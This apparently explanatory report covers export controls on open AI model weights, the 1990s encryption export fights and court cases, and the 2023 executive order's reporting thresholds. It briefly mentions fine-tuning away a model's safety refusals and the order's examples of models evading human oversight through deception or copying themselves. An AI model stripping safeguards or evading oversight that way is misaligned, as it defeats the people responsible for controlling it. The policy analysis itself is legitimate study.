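# Export controls on open AI model weights and the national security concerns behind them

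## What open weights are and how export law treats published information

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine, they make up the whole working model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, even if the training code and data stay private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through a service. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models running on their own servers (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026)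 lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send abroad, or share with foreigners at home, for reasons of security and foreign policy. Governments created them for weapons and later extended them to civil goods with military uses. They are a poor fit for model weights because publishing a file makes it available in every country at once. As of December 2026, no US rule requires a licence to publish model weights. That may change. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July 2026 the American and Chinese governments both signalled that they planned to rein in open-weight models.

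### What a holder of the weights can do

Someone who uses a closed model sends requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can see the requests, refuse them, close the account, or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these controls over someone who holds a model's weights. That person can run the model on private machines, where nobody else sees the requests, and can alter it by training it further, as companies routinely do to fit a model to their own products. They can also keep the model permanently. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights, it can take down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

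Further training can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Those refusals are stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can train them away, often easily, as Hedlin notes. The download also doesn't include the filters and monitoring that a provider runs around a closed model.

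People sometimes overstate the contrast with closed models. As a writer for Tech Policy Press points out, closed models can lose their safety features too, through fine-tuning (further training, which some providers offer as a service) and through distillation, in which someone trains another model on a closed model's answers to a great many questions. But a closed model's provider can stop the fine-tuning or close the account if it notices, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes this loss of control the starting point for any discussion of what export law can still achieve.

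Hardware limits who can run an open-weight model. Some models need specialised machines, while others are small enough for a personal device. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with access to the necessary computing power can use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks.

### Four security concerns

Open weights raise at least four national security concerns: military use by rival states, misuse by small groups, loss of a technical lead, and dependence on foreign models. These don't all call for the same remedy. If the US government forbade American developers to publish the weights of their most capable models, the ban would most directly address misuse by small groups. It would partly address military use and the loss of a technical lead, but would probably increase dependence on foreign models.

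A rival state's army could download an American model, train it on its own documents and use it for intelligence analysis or planning without the developer knowing. A ban would deny the army that copy, but how much it would lose depends on what else it has. China has strong models of its own, so its forces would lose only whatever margin the American open model has over the Chinese ones. Poorer states can download the Chinese models too, which limits what they would lose, even though AI offers cheap and widely available ways to improve unsophisticated weapons, as Cremean (2025) observes in *AI Export Controls*.

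Export controls are better suited to preventing misuse by small groups. The fear is that a handful of people could take a model, train away its refusals, and use it to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into computer systems. Such a group can't train a leading model itself, so if the most capable models stay closed, it must work through a provider that may be monitoring its use. Here too, the useful measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other sources already allow. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that is right, and if foreign developers go on publishing, an American ban would keep a new cyber capability out of general circulation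 for some months. That delay could be worthwhile because defenders can use it to repair software, but the protection wouldn't last, and the estimate doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

Another concern is the technical lead. An adversary that has a model's weights can study the model and develop competing systems, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. A ban on releasing weights would prevent this, but most of the leading American laboratories already withhold the weights of their best models, so the gain would be small. Adversaries could still distill models through closed services. Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models this way, according to the June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

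Dependence on foreign models is a concern about imports rather than exports. A contributor to Lawfare compares China's open models with the telecommunications networks that Chinese firms built abroad two decades ago. Ethiopia came to depend on one such network, and it needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because no supplier can switch off a model that a user has already downloaded. The user depends instead on the next version and on the tools around the model. A ban on publishing American models can't reduce this dependence, however large it is, because the ban would remove American models from the market and leave the Chinese ones. Hedlin argues for roughly the opposite policy, a national effort to develop safer American open-weight models.

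Some critics think a ban would fail even to prevent misuse. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by the Tech Policy Press writer, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. This is a good argument against banning the use of weights that are already public, but a weaker one against banning publication, because a publication ban would take effect while the developer still has the only copy. The problem with an American publication ban is that developers in other countries would remain free to publish. A contributor to Just Security similarly argues that attempts to keep public information from particular recipients would be porous, and that policy should consider the risk of each model and choose a suitable way to release it.

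### How the American system works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the US President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of US persons, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. The President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules govern exports of goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. The State Department controls weapons exports, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

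An exporter first has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out that this broadly includes every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. Being subject to the EAR puts an item under the regulations' jurisdiction but doesn't mean it needs a licence. By default, BIS's *General Prohibitions* lets a person go ahead without one unless the regulations affirmatively require it.

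Whether an export needs a licence depends on five things: the item's classification, its destination, the end user, the end use, and the exporter's own conduct, such as financing a weapons project. The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first ECCN for model weights dates from January 2025 and applies to certain closed models. GAO found that it remains legally in effect, although Commerce has told its staff not to enforce it. BIS uses the label EAR99 for items within its jurisdiction that are not on the list. Exporting an EAR99 item requires a licence only if the destination, the recipient or the use calls for one.

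An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including sending a file to a foreign server. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in a California office, the law treats the code as exported to the engineer's home country. Requirements for the same information can therefore differ considerably depending on who receives it and where. Just Security gives the example of controlled technical data that may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may trigger the deemed-export rule for a South African in the United States, and may be off limits for a Russian in Russia.

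The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, so it matters whether weights are technology or a kind of software. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for the same conclusion. One can argue the opposite, since people can't read weights any more than they can read object code. If that view prevailed, a company could give its weights to a foreign employee in California without exporting anything.

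BIS can also single out particular parties. The Entity List names foreign organisations and specifies which items exporters need a licence to send to each one, in addition to the licence requirements already attached to the control list. For some organisations, this covers every item subject to the EAR. BIS can also send an exporter an is-informed letter, which tells that company confidentially that specified exports now need a licence. BIS sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

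### The published exclusion

Nearly all of this machinery depends on the item being subject to the EAR, and 15 CFR 734.3(b)(3) takes a large class of things outside. Among them are information and software that "are published, as described in § 734.7". Under the current text, which stands in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists ways of getting there:

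- subscriptions open to any individual who wants the information;
- libraries and other public collections;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, meeting or trade show that the interested public can attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public";
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or the like to co-authors, reviewers, researchers or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

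The section has one exception for some encryption software and another for files ready for use in making a firearm on a computer-controlled machine, but none for model weights.

The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter whether weights count as one or the other. Posting on a public site counts as publishing, and § 734.7 doesn't require developers of ordinary software or technology to ask permission first. The test concerns restrictions on passing the item on, so terms that forbid certain uses of a model don't obviously fail it. A developer that gives weights to vetted applicants, on condition that they share them with nobody, would struggle to claim that it had published them. The exclusion covers only what is public. If a company posts its weights but keeps its training code private, the code stays subject to the EAR.

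A published item isn't subject to the EAR, so BIS generally can't impose a licence requirement on it later. If an item is subject to the EAR but currently needs no licence, BIS can still require one by adding a recipient to the Entity List or writing to the exporter.

### One file, sent privately and then posted

Suppose a company in California has trained a model, kept the weights to itself, and now proposes to send them to a laboratory in Beijing over a private link. The weights are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States and unpublished. Sending them to Beijing is an export because it transmits them out of the country.

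If the file has no ECCN and is therefore EAR99, whether the company needs a licence depends on the laboratory and on what BIS has told the company. If the laboratory is an ordinary civilian one and BIS has said nothing, the company may well be free to send the file. If the laboratory is on the Entity List with a requirement covering all items subject to the EAR, the company needs a licence. It also needs one if it knows that the laboratory intends to use the model for military intelligence (§ 744.22 of BIS's regulations), or if BIS has sent it an is-informed letter that covers the transfer.

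The law may forbid the company to send the file to the laboratory in Beijing but allow it to publish the file for everyone, including that laboratory. If the company posts the file on a public site, where anyone can download it for free and pass it on, the file counts as published and is no longer subject to the EAR. The laboratory can then download it despite being on the Entity List, because the prohibition on supplying listed organisations covers only items subject to the EAR. The company could even email the laboratory a copy afterwards without needing a licence on that ground.

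One control still applies after publication. US persons need a BIS licence to transmit any item, even one not subject to the EAR, or to perform any service, if they know or BIS informs them that this will support certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, or military intelligence in China and some other countries. An American engineer who helped the laboratory adapt the downloaded model for Chinese military intelligence would need a licence. The company that posted the file publicly probably would not, because a general awareness that somebody might misuse the model does not seem to amount to knowing that the posting will support such a use.

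Controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public discourse, according to Just Security. The futility argument holds for information that is already public, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to post a file that nobody else has, when a control could still work. That freedom has to be justified by the value of open publication, which the Harvard Law Review essay connects with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Whether that protection extends to weights is unsettled, and Vagle calls it unclear whether they are speech at all.

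The exclusion is a provision of the regulations, and BIS states in its *Scope* rules that they record how far it has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. BIS could try to add model weights to the exceptions in § 734.7, and a court might then have to decide whether the Constitution allows it. If BIS relied on the part of the 2018 Act that deals with emerging technologies, it would also have to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The first factor is close to what export lawyers call foreign availability, the extent to which a controlled item can be had from sources outside the controlling country. Cremean concludes from these factors that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and thinks this is why the agencies have imposed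 so few.

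## Encryption export controls and how they were relaxed

The exception for encryption software in § 734.7 is what remains of a much wider control. Through most of the 1990s, the US government treated posting an encryption program on a public website as an export that needed a licence, even if the author gave the program away. The government gave up most of that control in January 2000, after years of argument with software companies, academics and judges.

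Encryption software scrambles a message using an algorithm, which is a mathematical procedure, and a key, which works like a password. If the algorithm is sound, an eavesdropper without the key has to try keys one after another, so the protection depends on the number of possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

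### Why encryption counted as a munition

Until the 1970s, encryption in the United States was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a National Research Council committee, reports that the government classified the best techniques and that soldiers, diplomats and spies were their main users. Export law therefore treated encryption as a weapon. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996) describes the State Department's Munitions List as covering tanks, body armour, radar and cryptographic software able to keep information secret. Until 1983, every encryption export needed its own licence from the State Department.

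The government controlled encryption exports mainly to protect its ability to eavesdrop. In a declaration that Fletcher (1999) quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a senior State Department official wrote that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information the United States needed. The official first cited military communications on battlefields, ships and submarines, then terrorists and drug smugglers.

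Senior intelligence officials did not expect to keep strong encryption from foreigners forever, and they told the National Research Council committee that their ability to intercept messages would shrink in the long run. The committee concluded that the controls had two more modest purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, and they let the government examine each new product, and possibly influence its design, when a company applied for a licence. Delay worked best against smaller governments and companies, which were more likely to buy their encryption. Major powers designed their own, which American export law could not prevent.

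A memorandum from the White House (1996) also warned that international criminal organisations could use encryption products to threaten people in the United States and abroad. Export law was poorly suited to preventing this, since no American law restricted the encryption that people could buy or use at home. However, export law did weaken domestic encryption by affecting how companies designed their products.

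### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that a mass-market program could move from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list if it used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a 40-bit key. The move was valuable because the government would then review the product only once. To check that a program qualified, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the company sent back the encrypted result.

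Officials allowed stronger encryption where they thought its benefits outweighed the loss of intelligence. Products for banking transactions could use keys of any length, to protect the world's financial system. Products that verified a user's identity or detected tampering, without hiding content, were also exempt from the limit on key length. The State Department generally let American firms send stronger encryption to their own foreign subsidiaries, although it never wrote this practice into the regulations. But it also claimed control over some programs that contained no encryption, if they had an interface that let users add it.

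The National Research Council committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. By the time the committee reported, the limit was plainly too low. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with one graphics computer that cost $83,000. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

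The limit also affected Americans, who could legally use encryption of any strength. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but it limited the internet version to the exportable strength because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace, but the committee expected many of them to keep it. About half of the American industry's sales were abroad, and supporting two versions of a product cost more than supporting one.

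### Clipper and key recovery

The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The National Research Council found that the resulting federal standard met significant opposition from vendors and users. The chip was also poorly suited to export, because foreign customers would be buying telephones that the US government could tap.

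The administration then tried to use export permission as an inducement. In August 1995 it proposed easing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed". In late 1996 it offered companies a deal on 56-bit encryption, the strength of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved algorithm that banks and businesses already used widely. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, set out the terms in a rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

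Under that rule, a manufacturer could export ordinary 56-bit products until the end of 1998, after a single technical review, if it promised to build or market products with key recovery. Key recovery let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The manufacturer had to submit a business plan for doing so, and its permission lapsed every six months unless it met the plan's benchmarks. Products that already had key recovery could go to all but seven countries, provided the Bureau approved the agent who would hold the keys. The government was thus using export law to shape what companies built, including products for the domestic market.

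The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected in its 1996 bulletin *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* that the plan "institutionalizes a global government surveillance mechanism" without privacy safeguards. The group also pointed out that international communications would stay vulnerable, because the dominant hardware and software makers were American and had to follow American rules.

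### The book and the diskette

The export rules also affected programmers who wanted to publish encryption software rather than sell it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann may have broken the export rules, but closed the case in early 1996 without charging him, so no court had to decide whether giving software away online was an illegal export. Zimmermann later gave evidence in Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, where Judge Fletcher listed the investigation among several examples of the rules discouraging publication.

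In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which could be exported freely. Anyone who bought the book abroad could scan or type in the pages and build a working program from them. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a printed edition of a newer version.

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code for several encryption algorithms printed in its last part. The department answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing that source code. The department classified the diskette as a defence article and rejected his appeals in October 1994 and June 1995.

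Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Richey held that the law barred courts from reviewing the classification itself, but he considered Karn's claim that it violated his freedom of speech. He assumed that source code was speech, but decided that the government was not regulating it for its content, because officials objected to what foreigners could do with the diskette rather than to the ideas on it. The government therefore had to meet a lower standard, which required only an important interest and a restriction no broader than that interest required. Richey thought that intercepting foreign communications was a sufficient interest.

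Karn had argued that the restriction was pointless because the same algorithms were already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this, regarding it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. He added that foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from without the control. Karn had also conceded that encrypting something from the code printed in the book took more time and effort than using the diskette, and Richey found that a rational basis for treating them differently. It is rational if the aim is delay, but typing in the code takes only a few hours, and one person who does it can then copy the result for everyone else. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, without overturning the decision, because the rules had since changed.

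### Executive Order 13026

On 15 November 1996, Clinton's Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), and a memorandum of the same date moved civilian encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. For most goods, such a move would have meant much lighter treatment, but Clinton attached conditions that kept encryption under many of the old restrictions.

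One condition dealt with foreign availability. For items on the Commerce list, the law normally required officials to consider whether buyers could get something equivalent abroad. Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" from foreign sources, and that disclosing facts about those sources in public or in court would expose classified information. He therefore exempted encryption from the foreign availability provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to grant one even if an identical product was sold abroad.

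Clinton's order also set the condition that officials not treat encryption software as technology, which export law distinguishes from software and which roughly means the information needed to make or use something. Clinton wrote that encryption software required control because of its "functional capacity", not because of any informational value it might have. Earlier that year, a federal judge in California had held in Bernstein's case that source code was speech. The order gave the government a reply, which was that if it restricted code only because of what the code did when a computer ran it, the restriction arguably had nothing to do with speech.

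The Bureau of Export Administration applied this reasoning in its December 1996 rule. Encryption software would remain subject to the EAR even when publicly available, so the exclusion for published material no longer covered software posted online. The rule defined export to include posting the software on a website accessible from outside the United States, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The Bureau did not control printed source code, but it kept control of the same code on a diskette or CD and reserved the right to control print that a machine could scan easily. That reservation is hard to reconcile with the argument from function, because a scannable page encrypts nothing until someone scans it. The Bureau's real concern seems to have been how easily a reader could turn the text into a working program.

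Clinton also gave the Justice Department a vote on the bodies that reviewed licence applications, which brought police concerns into what had been mainly a matter for diplomats and intelligence agencies.

### How well the controls worked

There was evidence for part of the claim about foreign availability, even though the claim looks like a way of avoiding an awkward fact. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and critics cited its survey to show that the controls had failed. The National Research Council was less sure. Few foreign companies sold encryption as part of the general-purpose software that businesses used every day, a market American companies dominated, and a government study had found no such foreign products. Separate security programs were less convenient, so people used them less often and they posed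 less of a threat to interception. Holding back American products therefore slowed the use of encryption around the world, even though anyone determined to find a foreign program could do so.

The foreign programs also varied in quality. The committee found from brochures and manuals that a British product accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one had a master password that the vendor supplied. American programs were not obviously better. An amateur reviewer with ordinary programming tools had opened the protected files of four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

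Few people used encryption in the United States, where it was legal, so the National Research Council's committee thought that a general lack of interest in security, and not only export controls, probably explained its slow spread abroad. The committee also expected the controls' effect to fade. It called widespread private use of encryption inevitable in the long run, because export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. Restricting American products for too long would invite foreign companies into the market. If they took it over, the NSA would have a harder time keeping track of the encryption in use, and American industry would lose sales.

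The committee recommended that the government relax the controls progressively but keep some of them, to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust. It wanted 56-bit DES to be easily exportable, on condition that companies gave the government their products' full technical details in confidence. The administration adopted the 56-bit figure a few months later but made key recovery a condition, which the committee had not done. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that classified details, while important in particular operations, were not essential to the policy argument. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Clinton's insistence later that year that the facts about foreign availability had to stay out of public debate and out of court.

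The committee was too optimistic about DES. It thought 56-bit keys would be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could try them all. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. This showed that 56-bit encryption could not protect a business against a moderately rich opponent. The government was then still offering to allow 56-bit exports in return for promises about key recovery.

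### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption method, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to protest the export rules. Its source code fills fewer than four printed pages. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool for condensing data, and Bernstein showed how to build an encryption system around any such function. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, a version of it in plain English, and the academic paper explaining it. It withdrew its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued.

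In August 1997, District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein and barred the government from enforcing the rules against him. Her order had little immediate effect because she suspended it two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one.

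Writing for the majority, Fletcher first concluded that source code is expression, because programmers write it for other people to read and cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it. She also thought the government's argument was too broad, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and the same reasoning would then let officials license speech.

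A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which American courts allow only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules had few safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which Fletcher considered hardly a limit. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger the country, but the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would do so.

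Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as expressive, and it left open the status of object code, which computers run directly. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented even on source code. He argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and few can read it, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than speaking. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but not seek to have them struck down for everyone. Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, acknowledged that Nelson's view had some merit and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

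Fletcher's opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the court ordered a rehearing before a larger panel of judges (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*) and withdrew the opinion (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). Judges may still find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The government announced new rules before the rehearing. Bernstein amended his complaint in 2002 to challenge those as well, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional.

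Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the programs fell under the export controls. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained that code. The district court ruled against him, holding that encryption source code was too functional and not expressive enough to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code.

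The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. What the code does mattered only later in the analysis, when a court weighed the government's reasons for restricting it. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but required the government to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it directly and materially.

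Richey had not demanded this proof from the government in Karn's case, although both judges drew on the same Supreme Court decision about burning draft cards. The difference would matter a good deal in a dispute over foreign availability. If the same program were on sale all over Europe, the government could satisfy Richey by pointing to the President's judgment, but would probably struggle to satisfy Martin. Martin never had to apply the test to the encryption rules, because the government had rewritten them since the district court's decision and he sent the case back for that court to consider the new version.

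### The January 2000 rule and what remains of it

The White House had announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the order for a rehearing in Bernstein's case. The details came in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Other sales to governments still needed a licence, and the embargoes on seven countries, among them Iran and North Korea, remained. A company could generally start exporting to non-government customers 30 days after filing a complete request for review. Later that year, another rule dropped the waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

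Key recovery was no longer the price of exporting strong encryption. It survived only as one optional route.

The Bureau explained the change mainly in commercial terms, saying it wanted to simplify the rules, promote electronic commerce, protect privacy and give American companies new opportunities abroad. It also faced foreign pressure. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, had decided to free mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits, and American companies feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members. The Bureau didn't mention Bernstein's case as a reason. The timing makes it plausible that the government also wanted to avoid a final defeat in court, but the business reasons were strong enough to explain most of the change.

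The reversal was almost complete for people who published source code. The Bureau of Export Administration said it was taking account of open-source development, in which programmers share code publicly. Anyone could now post encryption source code without prior review, provided they charged no royalty on products made from it and sent the Bureau its location or a copy by the time they posted it. They could do this by email. They no longer had to block foreign visitors, and posting the code did not count as knowingly supplying a prohibited user, even though such a user could download it. Code that carried a royalty but was otherwise public could also be released without prior review if the Bureau was notified.

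BIS required that email for most published encryption code until 29 March 2021, when it dropped the requirement for code that uses standard cryptography, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Eases Encryption Reporting and Self-Classification Requirements* (2021). The requirement remains for non-standard cryptography. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised international standards body has approved. A programmer who publishes a messaging app built on a well-known algorithm therefore does not have to send the email. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) gives an example of code that still requires it, which is open-source code that calls on a closed, proprietary encryption tool.

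According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, published encryption source code is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it uses standard cryptography or if its author has emailed the notice to the US government. If an author publishes non-standard code without sending the notice, the code stays subject to the EAR, and sending it anywhere except Canada requires a licence or an applicable exception. The author doesn't need the government's approval to publish and doesn't have to wait for a reply.

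## The 2023 executive order on dual-use foundation models and the review of open weights

Anyone who publishes non-standard encryption code has to notify the US government but doesn't need its approval. The Biden administration took a similar approach to AI models. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). In it, he told the Commerce Department to collect information from the developers of the largest models and to study the effects of open weights, but he did not restrict the publication of any model.

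### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of the order defined a dual-use foundation model by these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which a model learns patterns from raw material such as text without people labelling it first.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, which is another name for weights.
- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
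- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Biden gave three examples of such performance. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in the software of many targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

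A model met the definition even if its developer included safeguards meant to block the dangerous use. This clause, like the wording about easy modification, suited open weights because users who download a model can remove its safeguards.

The definition's size test was a poorer fit. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that later studied open weights, took the minimum to be 10 billion parameters. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), some AI tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions. Size was also a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the company's older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on several benchmarks, but only the older model met the minimum.

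### What developers had to report

Biden based the order's reporting duties on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can work it out in advance. A developer can't measure a model's dangerous abilities until it has trained the model.

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President prepare industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about:

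- its training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy itself.

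The duty to report on possession and security made most sense for a closed model, whose developer wants to stop thieves from copying the weights. Once a company has published the weights, it can't know who possesses them and no longer has a reason to guard them. But Biden did not exempt open-weight developers, and the other required reports would have given the government useful information about their models before release.

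Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. This requirement applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

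### Estimating the compute behind Llama 3.1

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, used this calculation. The calculation leaves out a step called attention, which typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in the models the paper covered.

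Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and *AdditiveLLM* (2025) puts the Llama 3 training data at 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, or 38% of the reporting threshold, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta could have trained a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens before it had to report. One of the strongest open-weight models of its time was therefore well below the compute threshold, although it had far more parameters than the definition required.

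Smaller models are far below the threshold. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates 1.7 × 10^24 operations for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which is about a sixtieth of 10^26. Some larger models also need less compute than their size suggests. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

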